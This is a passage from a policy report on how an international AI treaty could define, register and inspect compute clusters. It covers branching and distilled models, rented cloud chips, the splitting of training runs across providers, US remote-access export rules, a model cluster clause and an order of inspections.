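The clause needs a rule for models that branch. Suppose a developer uses 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a base model and then makes two specialised versions, each with a further 0.2 × 10^25. Each version's total is 4.8 × 10^25, because it includes the base model's training. The campus has performed only 5.0 × 10^25, not the 9.6 × 10^25 obtained by adding the two totals, because it trained the base model once. Denain and Wu likewise count a base model only once when a company releases both the base and a fine-tuned version. When a developer merges several models by averaging their parameters, the merged model's total should include the computation used to train all of them, again counting any shared part once.

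Distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another (its teacher), is harder to cover. Reflection AI used it to combine separately trained expert models into one. The final model learned from the probabilities that the experts assigned to possible next words, so their training influenced it without their parameters being copied. A developer could train ten experts just below a limit and combine them this way. Adding every teacher's total to the final model's total would stop this, but it would also count the training of a commercial model against any small company that had used that model's answers. A reasonable compromise is to add a teacher's total only if the same developer trained the teacher.

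Runs that developers stop early can take up most of an installation's time, and the workload clause already covers them. In the Japanese project, jobs that users cancelled used 73.5% of the chip time. Konishi and colleagues explain that developers often set a generous maximum length for a run and stop it once the model no longer improves.

### What inspectors need between visits

Each way of counting requires different records:

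| What the treaty limits | Continuous records | What a single visit cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips (place and network tests) | Every arrival or departure of chips, and every new link | Chips that left the day before |
| Peak size of a run | Number of chips in each run, at least every hour | A larger run the previous night |
| Average size of a run | Chip-hours of each run, for at least the length of the window | Any other day in the window |
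| Total computation | Chip-hours, speed and number format of each job, with hashes of its first and last checkpoints | How much training the model had already received |

The hashes let inspectors link jobs that belong to the same training run. The first checkpoint of a resumed job should match the last checkpoint of an earlier one. If the operator claims that a job started from scratch, inspectors can have its first checkpoint tested in a secure facility, since an untrained model produces nonsense.

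The records must also cover time that the operator has not assigned to a large run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

How strict this has to be depends on the limit. Over 90 days, the 60,000-chip campus has 129.6 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 70 million of them, so verified records for half the chip-hours would be enough to rule it out. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 700,000, or 0.5% of the total, so inspectors could hardly ignore small jobs. If jobs on four servers or fewer used 4.6% of the chip-hours, as they did in the Japanese project, that would be more than eight times what a banned run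 needs.

Chip-hours are easy to add up but can greatly overstate computation. On the research cluster in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), half the jobs used less than 5% of their chips' processing units on average. Inspectors can start by multiplying chip-hours by peak speed, which gives the most computation the chips could have done. If that maximum is below the limit, they need no further measurements. For Beam's first stage, the maximum is about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 16-bit precision. An estimate based on the model's size and training data is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or one-eighth as much.

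Runs between the two figures need a better measurement. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) presents a way to estimate utilisation from counters built into the chips, without changing the users' software. Across 608 training jobs on H100s, the estimates had a correlation of 0.78 with the figures from the training software. The comparison also exposed two errors in how that software counted operations, so even an honest declaration can be wrong. That correlation is high enough to find suspicious jobs but too low to show whether a run stopped just short of a limit, even if inspectors could trust the operator's telemetry.

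Operators would have to keep these records for as long as a checkpoint exists. A developer can put a model aside for two years and then resume training it, and the treaty's count has to continue from the old total.

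## Rented chips and cloud tenants

Keeping such records is simplest when the company that runs the chips also trains the model, but many developers rent their chips. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*, the AI developer Anthropic signed a $45 billion computing agreement with the cloud company Nscale in August 2026. Under such an agreement, the cloud company has the hardware records and the developer has the model records, so a treaty must specify who declares the cluster.

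### Who should declare

Up to four parties share the facts about a rented cluster, and each knows something the others may not:

| Party | What it can declare | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | Floor space, power and cooling | How many chips its customers have installed |
| Owner of the chips | Chip models, serial numbers and delivery addresses | Who uses the chips |
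| Cloud operator | Links between machines, and the hours each tenant used | What a tenant computes, and what it rents elsewhere |
| Tenant | Everything it rents, and the models it trains | Where its machines are and how they are connected |

The four companies may also come from four different states. Each state is accountable to the other treaty parties for what it declares, but it learns these facts only from the companies.

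It seems most workable for the operator to declare the hardware and the tenant to declare its use. If the two declarations don't match, inspectors know where to start. When no operator comes forward, the building's owner is a useful fallback, because someone must have signed the lease and the power contract.

When chips change hands, responsibility for them should also pass to the new holder. An American export rule of November 2026 takes this approach. It applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the chips, including a data centre operator that had no part in importing them, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

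### Many small tenants, or one large one

Suppose a treaty has a size limit of 20,000 H100s. In one case, an operator has 24,000 H100s in one hall, on one fast network, and rents eight each to 3,000 tenants. In another, five providers in five cities each have 15,000 H100s at one site. A developer rents 12,000 from each provider and trains one model on all 60,000.

| Rule | 3,000 small tenants | One tenant, five providers |
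|---|---|---|
| Place | One cluster of 24,000 | Five clusters of 15,000 |
| Network | One cluster of 24,000 | Five clusters of 15,000, unless fast lines join the sites |
| Workload, counted by job | At most 8 chips per cluster | Five clusters of 12,000 |
| Workload, counted by model | At most 8 chips per cluster | One cluster of 60,000 |
| Sum for each tenant | At most 8 chips per tenant | 60,000 |

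The place and network tests put the first case above the limit but miss the second. The first result is defensible because the operator could end the contracts and use all 24,000 chips itself. The operator should therefore have to register the hall, but its tenants should have no duties merely because they share a building.

In the second case, no provider has 20,000 chips, and each provider's scheduler lists a job of 12,000. The count reaches 60,000 only if it includes all the chips used to train the model or all the chips rented by the tenant. Lowering the size limit would bring all five sites into the register, but as five unconnected entries.

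Adding up by tenant has the practical advantage that inspectors can do it from contracts, before any training starts. Adding up by model requires technical proof that the sites work together. But the tenant's total includes chips that only answer users, and it misses a group of independent tenants who pool their chips for one model. A treaty therefore needs both sums. The one for tenants could read:

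> A tenant's capacity is the number of AI chips it has reserved plus the largest number of other AI chips it uses at one time, regardless of who owns the chips or where they are. Tenants under common control, and anyone who rents chips on their behalf, count as one tenant.

Without the distinction between reserved and other chips, anyone with an account at a large cloud company could appear to have access to its whole fleet. The last sentence also matters for resellers, because a company that rents 10,000 chips and passes them on to a hundred customers is not a large developer. If all the chips go to a single customer, the reseller may be hiding a large developer.

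### Compute structuring

In compute structuring, an AI developer divides its work among cloud providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. People who launder money sometimes do the equivalent with a large sum, dividing it into deposits small enough that no bank has to report them, which banks call structuring.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, considers a run divided among one provider's data centres relatively easy to detect, because that provider has all the records. When several providers are involved, none of them has them all. A developer using 60,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, split equally among five providers, would reach the former US reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 49 days, but each provider would have supplied only 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

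One proposed remedy is for providers to report customers well before they reach the limit. Ansari describes a scheme by the researchers Egan and Heim in which each provider adds up a customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the first warning came at one-tenth of 10^26 FLOP, all five providers would issue it after about 24 days, halfway through the run. An authority that received all five warnings would see the pattern if they named the same customer.

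Avoiding every warning would take at least ten providers, and *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that even finding more than ten with enough capacity would be a formidable challenge. This argument is probably weaker now than it was in 2024. Kryś and colleagues conclude that low-communication training has made structuring significantly more feasible, although they are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it. They also warn that work on identifying customers and monitoring workloads is advancing too slowly to deal with it.

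Early warnings work much better for high limits than for low ones. A warning at one-tenth of the MIRI draft's lower limit would trigger at 10^21 FLOP, which two servers with 16 H100s in total can reach in about 18 hours. Providers would have to report almost everyone who rented two such servers for a day.

The sum also depends on knowing who the customer is. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes adapting the "know your customer" (KYC) rules that require banks to establish who is behind an account. Providers would have to check whether several customers are the same entity, but shell companies can hide the ultimate owner. California's bill SB 1047 offered a legal answer. It would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies liable together if they had arranged their structure to avoid liability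 and this would hinder the recovery of penalties.

Researchers disagree about whether activity on the chips would reveal a training run that has been split up. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites an argument that such runs are detectable, but objects that detection depends on every provider recognising training on its own chips, and that the defence "collapses" if tenants can disguise training as other work. A rule that counts all of a tenant's chip-hours, whatever their use, doesn't require providers to recognise training, but it causes more false alarms about companies that only serve users.

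Random checks are another possible solution. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of their work, which inspectors would read from a random sample of chips. The paper proves that a developer cannot lower its chance of detection by spreading a run over more chips for less time each. If inspectors sample 100 chips out of a million, they have a 45% chance of picking at least one from a run that used 6,000 chips. If the same run used 60,000 chips for a tenth of the time, the chance is 99.8%, as long as each chip saved at least one snapshot during the run. However, inspectors would have to sample from all the providers, and a provider in a state outside the treaty could refuse.

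### Whose quota chips abroad belong to

The problem is harder for inspectors when the tenant and provider are in different states. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal involved 32 GB200 systems and was worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator reportedly bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer. Alibaba and ByteDance face similar claims that they trained their models in rented data centres in South-East Asia.

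The 32 systems amount to about 5,800 H100-equivalents. If a treaty gave each state a quota of computing power, it could count them toward the quota of Indonesia, where they are located, or China, where the tenant is based. If an American cloud company owned them, they could also count toward the U.S. quota.

If rented chips counted only against the host state's quota, a state that had used up its own quota could keep adding computing power by renting abroad. If they counted only against the quota of the tenant's state, a country full of rented data centres would have almost nothing counted against it, although its government could seize the machines. The tenant's state would also have to answer for hardware that its officials have no right to inspect.

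Drafters can solve this by requiring two accounts. The host state's account would cover installed chips, and the tenant state's account would cover the computation its companies perform, at home or abroad. INF Tech's chips would then appear in both, so a world total would have to use only one kind of account. The accounts could also be checked against each other, because every foreign tenant listed in Indonesia's account should appear in its home state's account.

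The second account is particularly useful when the host state has not joined the treaty. Inspectors cannot enter its data centres, but a member state can require its companies to declare what they rent there. If instead the tenant's state has not joined, the host would have to count the computation in its own account or refuse the customer.

The United States has tried both methods in its export rules. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, gave companies that received chips a yearly allowance. According to JD Supra, the rule required them to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security when they had used it up. The bureau's new rule instead depends on who uses the chips remotely and where that company's ultimate parent is headquartered.

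### American rules on remote access

For most of the cloud industry's history, American export law did not cover rented computing. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that export controls did not apply to providing computing capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued the opinion, barred exports of advanced chips to third countries in October 2023 if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this wording did not expressly cover rented capacity, so Chinese companies could apparently rent chips abroad that they could not buy. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always covered rental. A treaty can avoid this kind of dispute by stating that the right to use a chip remotely counts.

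The Remote Access Security Act would provide a clearer basis for such controls by letting the bureau regulate remote access as it regulates exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported in mid-November that it had not cleared the Senate.

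The bureau went ahead without it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule, took effect on 19 November 2026, with comments open until 19 January 2027. Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies from China, Macau or certain other states. Since one H100 has a TPP of 15,840, the line corresponds to

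12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s.

INF Tech's reported rental would be more than seven times as large. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Parts of the rule would be useful in a treaty. It covers chips that are already installed if their use changes, so a new tenant can trigger a duty even when no hardware moves. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it also covers customers that train or provide models *for* a restricted company. If a data centre will not supply enough information about its customers, the authorities presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. A similar presumption would help treaty inspectors because it would remove the advantage of keeping poor records.

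The rule's method of adding up capacity is less suitable. It counts chips at one data centre or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Five unrelated providers that share a customer do not obviously fit that description. The rule therefore seems to combine a place test with a network test, without totalling each tenant's capacity across providers.

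It is also unclear whether to add together the chips used by several restricted tenants at one site. Ten Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would exceed the line together but not individually. WilmerHale's summary refers to the access that restricted "companies" receive, while Katten's refers to access for "a" restricted company. A treaty should specify whether its limit applies to each restricted tenant or to all of them combined.

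WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the legal authority for all of this, because the bureau had supported the bill in Congress. A court could still narrow the rule.

An older export rule requires a licence if a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, meaning it uses more than 50% of the computing. ABP Live, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia similarly will not sell to customers who rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies. A percentage threshold would work badly in a treaty. A 50% threshold could cover a tenant using 600 chips in a 1,000-chip data centre but miss one using 40,000 chips in a 100,000-chip data centre.

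### Customer identification and SB 1047

Executive Order 14110 also required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Since the order was revoked, customer checks have returned mainly as conditions for exporting chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows case-by-case approval of some chip exports to China. It requires the recipient to use strict know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule extends such checks to data centres worldwide, and they include checking whether restricted companies indirectly own or control a customer.

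SB 1047 would have placed duties on operators directly, whether the customer was foreign or American. They applied to anyone who ran a computing cluster, as the bill defined it, when a customer used enough capacity to train a model covered by the bill. In AGORA's copy of the text, the operator had to:

- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, contact details and means of payment
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale
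- keep the internet addresses from which the customer gained access, with dates and times
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request
- be able to shut down promptly the resources the customer was using to train or run models

These duties had weaknesses that a treaty should avoid. Each operator checked only its own customers, and a provider below the bill's limit of about 101,000 H100s had no duties, which would exempt all five providers in the earlier example. The fine for a first violation was at most $50,000, less than the price of two H100s, and total fines for related violations could not exceed $10 million.

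### What a cloud operator can show an inspector

Operators already collect much of what inspectors need, because they use it for billing and fraud detection. Ansari lists network data, hardware configurations, chip-hours, chip types and power draw, and rates the use of this data as deployable today. Contracts also give the customer's name and reserved capacity. Placement records show whether the operator put a tenant's machines close together on a fast network, as large training runs usually require, or scattered them wherever there was room.

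These records cover only the operator's own fleet, not machines the tenant owns or rents from the operator's competitors. They may not identify the real user, since a tenant can resell its capacity. Under the November rule, operators may need to know their customers' customers, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information. A treaty would have to require every large rental contract to give operators that right.

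Operators can only partly tell what a tenant is computing. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power and memory traffic. But nobody has systematically tested it against tenants who disguise their work. How much an operator can measure also depends on the service it sells. If it rents out whole servers and lets the tenant install the operating system, it cannot run monitoring software on them without the tenant's agreement.

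Confidential computing further limits what a cloud operator can see of a tenant's work. The hardware encrypts the tenant's code, data and model whenever they leave a protected area, so even the operator's administrators cannot read them. Before sending anything, the tenant can request an attestation from the hardware, which is a signed certificate that the machine is genuine and runs the expected software. Hospitals, banks and developers who rent from a competitor all have good reasons to want this protection.

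The operator can still see how many chips the tenant has, how long it uses them, how much power they draw and how much data enters and leaves. Inspectors can use the chip-hours to calculate the most computation the tenant could have done, which is about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP for 12,000 H100s over 30 days at 16-bit precision. A treaty could count this maximum against the tenant's allowance unless the tenant proved that it had used less. Tenants could then keep their work completely secret, but they would use up their allowance faster.

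Power measurements may also reveal something about the workload. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* points out that a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so it uses more energy. Encryption does not change this. But energy measurements cannot identify the model, so they cannot show whether tenants at two providers are training the same one.

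### Tenants' secrets

Even a list of names and chip-hours can be sensitive, since a competitor might use it to work out when a developer has started training its next large model. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that providers who exchanged customer data could also face antitrust problems, and proposes a technical system that would let them compare records without disclosing the details.

A central registry would be simpler. It could give each tenant a number, and every provider would report chip-hours under that number. Providers would learn nothing about one another's customers, and inspectors would ask for a name only when a tenant's total crossed a limit. The registry would be a valuable target for spies, so it should hold as little information as possible and none of the tenants' code or data. SB 1047 made a similar concession to privacy by letting operators ask a corporate customer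 for the company's contact details instead of an individual's.

The loss of privacy seems acceptable if the first warning comes at 10^25 FLOP. A tenant with 100 H100s would need about eight years to reach that threshold at 40% utilisation, so the registry would rarely need to examine a university or a small firm. With limits as low as those in the MIRI draft, the registry would hold information about nearly every business that trains a model, and the case for disclosure would have to rest on the much greater danger that the draft attributes to small runs.

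Confidential computing might eventually reduce the conflict. A tenant could run a small program inside the protected area that reported only the number of operations and a hash of the model, and an attestation would prove to inspectors that it was the agreed program. Matching hashes from two providers would reveal a joint run without disclosing the model. Ansari counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature tools a treaty would need. A government could also try to extract a chip's signing keys to forge attestations. For now, inspectors would have to rely on the operator's records and the tenant's declaration, with a right to demand a re-run in a secure facility when the two conflict.

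## Writing a combined definition and inspecting against it

An invented example with four buildings shows how much the tests' results can differ. A company has buildings A1 and A2 on one campus, with 40,000 H100s each and a full-speed network between them. Its site B, 300 kilometres away, has 30,000 H100s and an 800 Gbit/s link to the campus. Hall C has 60,000 H100s on one network and belongs to a cloud provider, which rents 5,000 to each of 12 unrelated tenants. Under the treaty, parties must register every cluster above 50,000 H100-equivalents.

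| Test | How it groups the chips | Clusters above 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Place, by building | A1 40,000; A2 40,000; B 30,000; C 60,000 | C |
| Place, by campus | A 80,000; B 30,000; C 60,000 | A and C |
| Network, any link over 100 Gbit/s | A with B 110,000; C 60,000 | A with B, and C |
| Network, at least 1 Gbit/s per chip | A 80,000; B 30,000; C 60,000 | A and C |
| Workload, with one run across A and B | A with B 110,000; twelve groups of 5,000 in C | A with B |

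Counting by building gives the strangest result, because the company's campus stays off the register although it has more chips than C. The two network rules give different results for B. B's link provides 800 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 0.027 Gbit/s per chip, far below the minimum of 1 Gbit/s and below the 0.1 Gbit/s suggested earlier for the network test.

But B could still join a training run with A. If the sites exchanged updates only every 100 steps and sent 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, they would benefit from training together with one four-hundredth of the usual bandwidth, or about 0.00025 Gbit/s per chip and 7.5 Gbit/s for all of B. A minimum low enough to catch such runs would count almost any two data centres with good internet connections as one cluster, so a per-chip minimum can't determine whether A and B train together.

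### Registration and the cap

Suppose the treaty also forbids any training run on more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Drafters could use one definition for both the register and this cap, or a different one for each. The next table compares three options. It counts chips as in one place if they are on the same campus, and as on one network if they are joined by any link over 100 Gbit/s. In the middle column, A1 and A2 train one model while B only handles user requests. In the last column, A and B train one model together.

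| Combination | B works separately | A and B train together |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test suffices, for both duties | A with B and C register; A with B exceeds the cap | Same result |
| All three tests required, for both duties | Only A registers; nobody exceeds the cap | Same result |
| Place or network for registration, joint use for the cap | A with B and C register; nobody exceeds the cap | A with B and C register; A with B exceeds the cap |

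Only the tiered version, in the last row, distinguishes the two situations. If passing any one test is enough for every purpose, the company breaks the cap by owning a fast cable, even if B never trains anything. If the treaty requires all three tests, B never counts because it is on a different campus, so a run on 110,000 chips is legal. Campus A would also drop off the register whenever A1 and A2 worked on separate models, and return when they resumed a joint run.

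The tiered version also suits what inspectors can find out, because joint use, the hardest criterion to prove, matters only for the cap. It helps cloud companies too. In Hall C, the provider registers 60,000 chips, but its tenants' separate jobs stay well below the cap. If a single customer controlled all 12 tenants, its largest possible run there would use 60,000 chips, which is still legal unless the customer also rents elsewhere.

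A party could register everything correctly and then deny that its sites work together, and inspectors might spend years trying to prove otherwise. The treaty can deal with this by assigning the burden of proof.

### An illustrative clause

> 1. AI chips form one cluster if they are on one campus, or if dedicated links with a total capacity of more than 100 Gbit/s join them, directly or through other sites. Ownership and distance make no difference.
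> 2. Each party shall register every cluster above 50,000 H100-equivalents and list its sites and links.
> 3. No training run may use more than 100,000 H100-equivalents at any time. Inspectors shall presume that all chips in a registered cluster work on one run.
> 4. A party may rebut this presumption for any group of chips by showing, with records or physical limits that inspectors can check, that the group does not work on the same run as the others. The group stays on the register.
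> 5. If a party moves, sells, leases or disconnects part of a cluster, the chips still count as one cluster for twelve months. Inspectors may end this period early if the groups have separate operators and no links between them.

A dedicated link is a line, or a share of one, that the operator has reserved for traffic between the sites. Ordinary internet connections don't count, because large data centres often have ones above 100 Gbit/s, and including them could make much of the world's AI hardware a single cluster under paragraph 1. The workload definition given earlier would determine what "the same run" means in paragraphs 3 and 4, so a run over the public internet would still fall under the cap.

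Without the last sentence of paragraph 4, a successful rebuttal would make B a separate site of 30,000 chips, below the registration line. Inspectors would lose their right to watch it just when the company had the most reason to misuse it.

Paragraph 5 sets a fixed period of twelve months so that inspectors don't have to judge why a company moved its servers. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues forbids a party to break up a cluster in order to evade registration, but a company can nearly always give another reason for the move, such as cheaper power. The fixed period burdens companies that reorganise for honest reasons, and the early release is meant for them.

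The presumption has some precedent. The MIRI draft treats any unauthorised AI development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and mentions no way to rebut this. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, others can take a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and suggest that a treaty could also make the refusal itself a violation. The clause above is milder than the MIRI draft because a party can rebut the presumption with evidence.

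### An honest party under the clause

If the company is honest and B only answers users, it registers A and B as one cluster of 110,000 chips. Inspectors then presume that all the chips are being used for a single run, which would be illegal, so the company has to rebut that presumption from the start. As long as operators control most of the monitoring software, an honest company may find it nearly as hard to prove its sites are separate as inspectors would to prove they are not.

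Two things make this easier. The company only has to rebut the presumption for 10,000 chips, because the remaining 100,000 are within the cap. And it can use a physical limit instead of records. The limit of 1 Mbit/s for each group of 128 H100s from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would give 10,000 chips about 78 Mbit/s in total, enough to answer users in text. An update the size of DeepSeek-R1's gradient would take

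(1.34 × 10^12 × 8) ÷ (78 × 10^6) ≈ 137,000 seconds ≈ 38 hours,

so these chips could not exchange updates every few minutes with the rest. Inspectors would seal the limiting device and check that every line into that part of B passes through it. The company would need their help to load a new model quickly. Switching 10,000 chips off under seal would also work, but would waste hardware worth about $310 million at 2025 prices.

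Five of the eight proposals for AI agreements surveyed in *How to Catch a GPU* would slow connections through limits on bandwidth or signal delay. Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's technical body impose such limits to separate permitted inference from forbidden training. If no method gives enough assurance, their draft requires the owner to switch the chips off. That would be a harsh default for all of B, which is one reason to let the party choose which 10,000 chips to restrict.

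### A party acting in bad faith

A dishonest party would gain nothing by transferring A2 to a shell company, because paragraph 1 ignores ownership. Replacing the 800 Gbit/s link with ten 80 Gbit/s lines, each leased by a different company, doesn't help either, because the clause adds up their bandwidth. If the party unplugs B the day before an inspection, B still counts with A for a year.

Building new sites that never had a dedicated link is a much better way to evade the cap. Three campuses with 40,000 H100s each could train one model over the internet on 120,000 chips. The run would break the cap, but none of the campuses would appear on the register, and inspectors would have no reason to presume anything about them. This is possible because the registration line is half the cap, so three sites below the line are enough for a forbidden run. If parties had to register every cluster above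 10,000 H100-equivalents, the same evasion would take at least 11 sites. A lower line would require more inspections, but that seems worthwhile here. Satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so outsiders would have a fair chance of finding unregistered sites just above the new line.

The party could also submit false records as a rebuttal. Paragraph 4 makes this harder, since records count only if inspectors can check them. If a log conflicted with the readings from a sealed electricity meter, the presumption would stand. The party would need to forge a complete and consistent set of records, which takes more work and more accomplices than a simple denial.

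A rival government could also act in bad faith, alleging links between sites only to obtain records of what the chips there do. The presumption should therefore apply only after inspectors have found a link themselves. Even then, the inspectors need not share the records with the rival, which only needs to know whether the rebuttal succeeded.

### The order of inspection

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into three questions: whether declared uses comply with the rules, whether a party has accounted for all use of its known data centres, and whether it has hidden data centres. The inspection steps below start with known sites because inspectors must know what a site contains before they can judge its records. Evidence of a hidden site can justify going straight to a challenge inspection.

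| Step | Dispute it settles | Finding that triggers the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Which chips and sites the party accepts responsibility for, and where it draws the boundaries | A cluster above the registration line, or a smaller site that may belong to one |
| Baseline count | How many chips each site holds, and of what type | Lines leaving a site, or space and chips missing from the declaration |
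| Network survey | Which sites form one cluster | Dedicated links above 100 Gbit/s in total |
| Continuing records | Whether the chips in a cluster work on one run | Missing records, unexplained chip time, or traffic that looks like training |
| Challenge inspection | Whether the party has hidden chips or given false records | A violation or a refusal, which goes to the treaty's governing council |

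*How to Catch a GPU* expects most existing chips to come under control through the declarations that states make when they join. Other parties can't fully check those declarations from outside. Epoch AI used public sources to look for large facilities only, and the ones it located hold just 15% of the world's leading AI chips. But a declaration can expose a disagreement before inspectors visit. If the company lists A1 and A2 as two clusters of 40,000, other parties can see from a map that it has misapplied the campus rule.

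For the baseline count, a treaty could adapt the procedure for checking exported American chips described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Inspectors first collect the export licence, the buyer's statement of intended use, a list of serial numbers, a floor plan or rack map, and dispatch and arrival records for each shipment. On site, they check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, compare the racks with the operator's equipment database, and take photographs marked with the time and place. Their report lists the chips they verified, every discrepancy, and the operator's explanation or plan to correct it.

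This procedure assumes a mostly cooperative operator. Sampling at random from the operator's list can reveal missing chips, but not unlisted ones. If the provider declared 48,000 chips in C, every sampled number might be correct while another 12,000 chips ran in a room missing from the rack map. Treaty inspectors therefore also need to enter every room and compare the building's power draw with the chip count. They should keep photographs and screenshots in a sealed archive on site, since a government might refuse to let pictures of a sensitive hall leave the country.

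Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable today, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. He also cites a four-level scale for AI audits by Miles Brundage and colleagues, who consider the highest level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. A treaty could start with baseline counts at once, but should not depend on all the later steps working perfectly from the first day.

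Once the counts agree, inspectors would use the network survey to set the cluster's boundary. At A, they would trace the outgoing lines, find the 800 Gbit/s link and treat B as part of the same cluster. If a fast line led to an undeclared building, they would have grounds for a challenge inspection there without waiting for records.

Under the presumption, the company then needs continuing records or a physical limit. Regular transfers of more than a terabyte in both directions over the link between A and B would suggest joint training, but copying a model from A to B once a week would not. The records also have to track chips when they move. Scher and colleagues require 14 days' notice and approval from the technical body before anyone moves AI chips, so that inspectors can watch the move and update the count. The traffic recorder proposed by Cankaya and colleagues would supply raw evidence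 of what a known cluster did, but it was not meant to find undeclared chips. No record from A or B can reveal a third site that has no link to them.

### Challenge inspections

*How to Catch a GPU* finds challenge inspections in six of the eight proposals it compares. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a dispute starts with a request for clarification, which the other state must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the draft's Executive Council then calls for an inspection, the state has 24 hours to open the site. During those 24 hours, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.

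The search makes it hard to remove the hardware. The 30,000 chips at B would fill 3,750 servers, which nobody could carry out unnoticed in a day. But an operator can stop a job or delete files in minutes, so a challenge inspection can settle a dispute about hidden chips much more reliably than a dispute about how known chips were used. During the six days allowed for clarification and access, 110,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could also perform about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a quarter of the former US reporting threshold for a single run. Monitoring should therefore continue during a dispute, and the treaty could require the party to preserve checkpoints and logs once it receives the request.

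A more serious problem is that either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and it must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run independent verification efforts, but an intelligence agency can't demand entry to a building. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Because the AI treaty's council would have only two members, the treaty could simply exclude the accused state from the vote.

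The draft also requires both the accusing and the accused state to approve the inspectors, so the technical body should have an agreed list ready before any dispute arises. Each state faces at most 20 challenge inspections a year, which is enough to investigate suspicions about a few large campuses but too few for a run divided among a hundred small buildings. Counting simultaneous visits to sites in one suspected run as a single inspection would help.

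Employees may supply the evidence that starts a challenge. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to circumvent on-chip and external monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress, but think whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with relatively little preparation. Interviews may be especially useful in disputes about splitting, because a technician who disconnected B knows when it happened and may know whether anyone planned to reconnect it.

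If the party refuses access, inspectors can apply the presumption by estimating B's capacity from its power supply and adding all of it to A's. The party would then be treated as over the cap and would have to open the site to show otherwise. For confirmed violations, the draft lets the council require more monitoring, make the party give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

### Changing the definition

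The clause's rule that ownership makes no difference could last for decades, but its figure of 50,000 H100-equivalents may be too high within a year or two. Scher and colleagues put their best-guess numbers in the main text to make the draft concrete, though they say that such details might not belong there in a real treaty. They cite as a model the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA.

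For the clause above, the main text would contain the tests, the presumption and the rule against splitting. A technical annex would hold the numbers, the measurement methods and a list that converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents. The list needs a new entry whenever a manufacturer releases a new chip, so parties should not have to negotiate each entry.

The MIRI draft lets the Director-General, who heads the technical body, immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of covered clusters and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and any council member can veto it.

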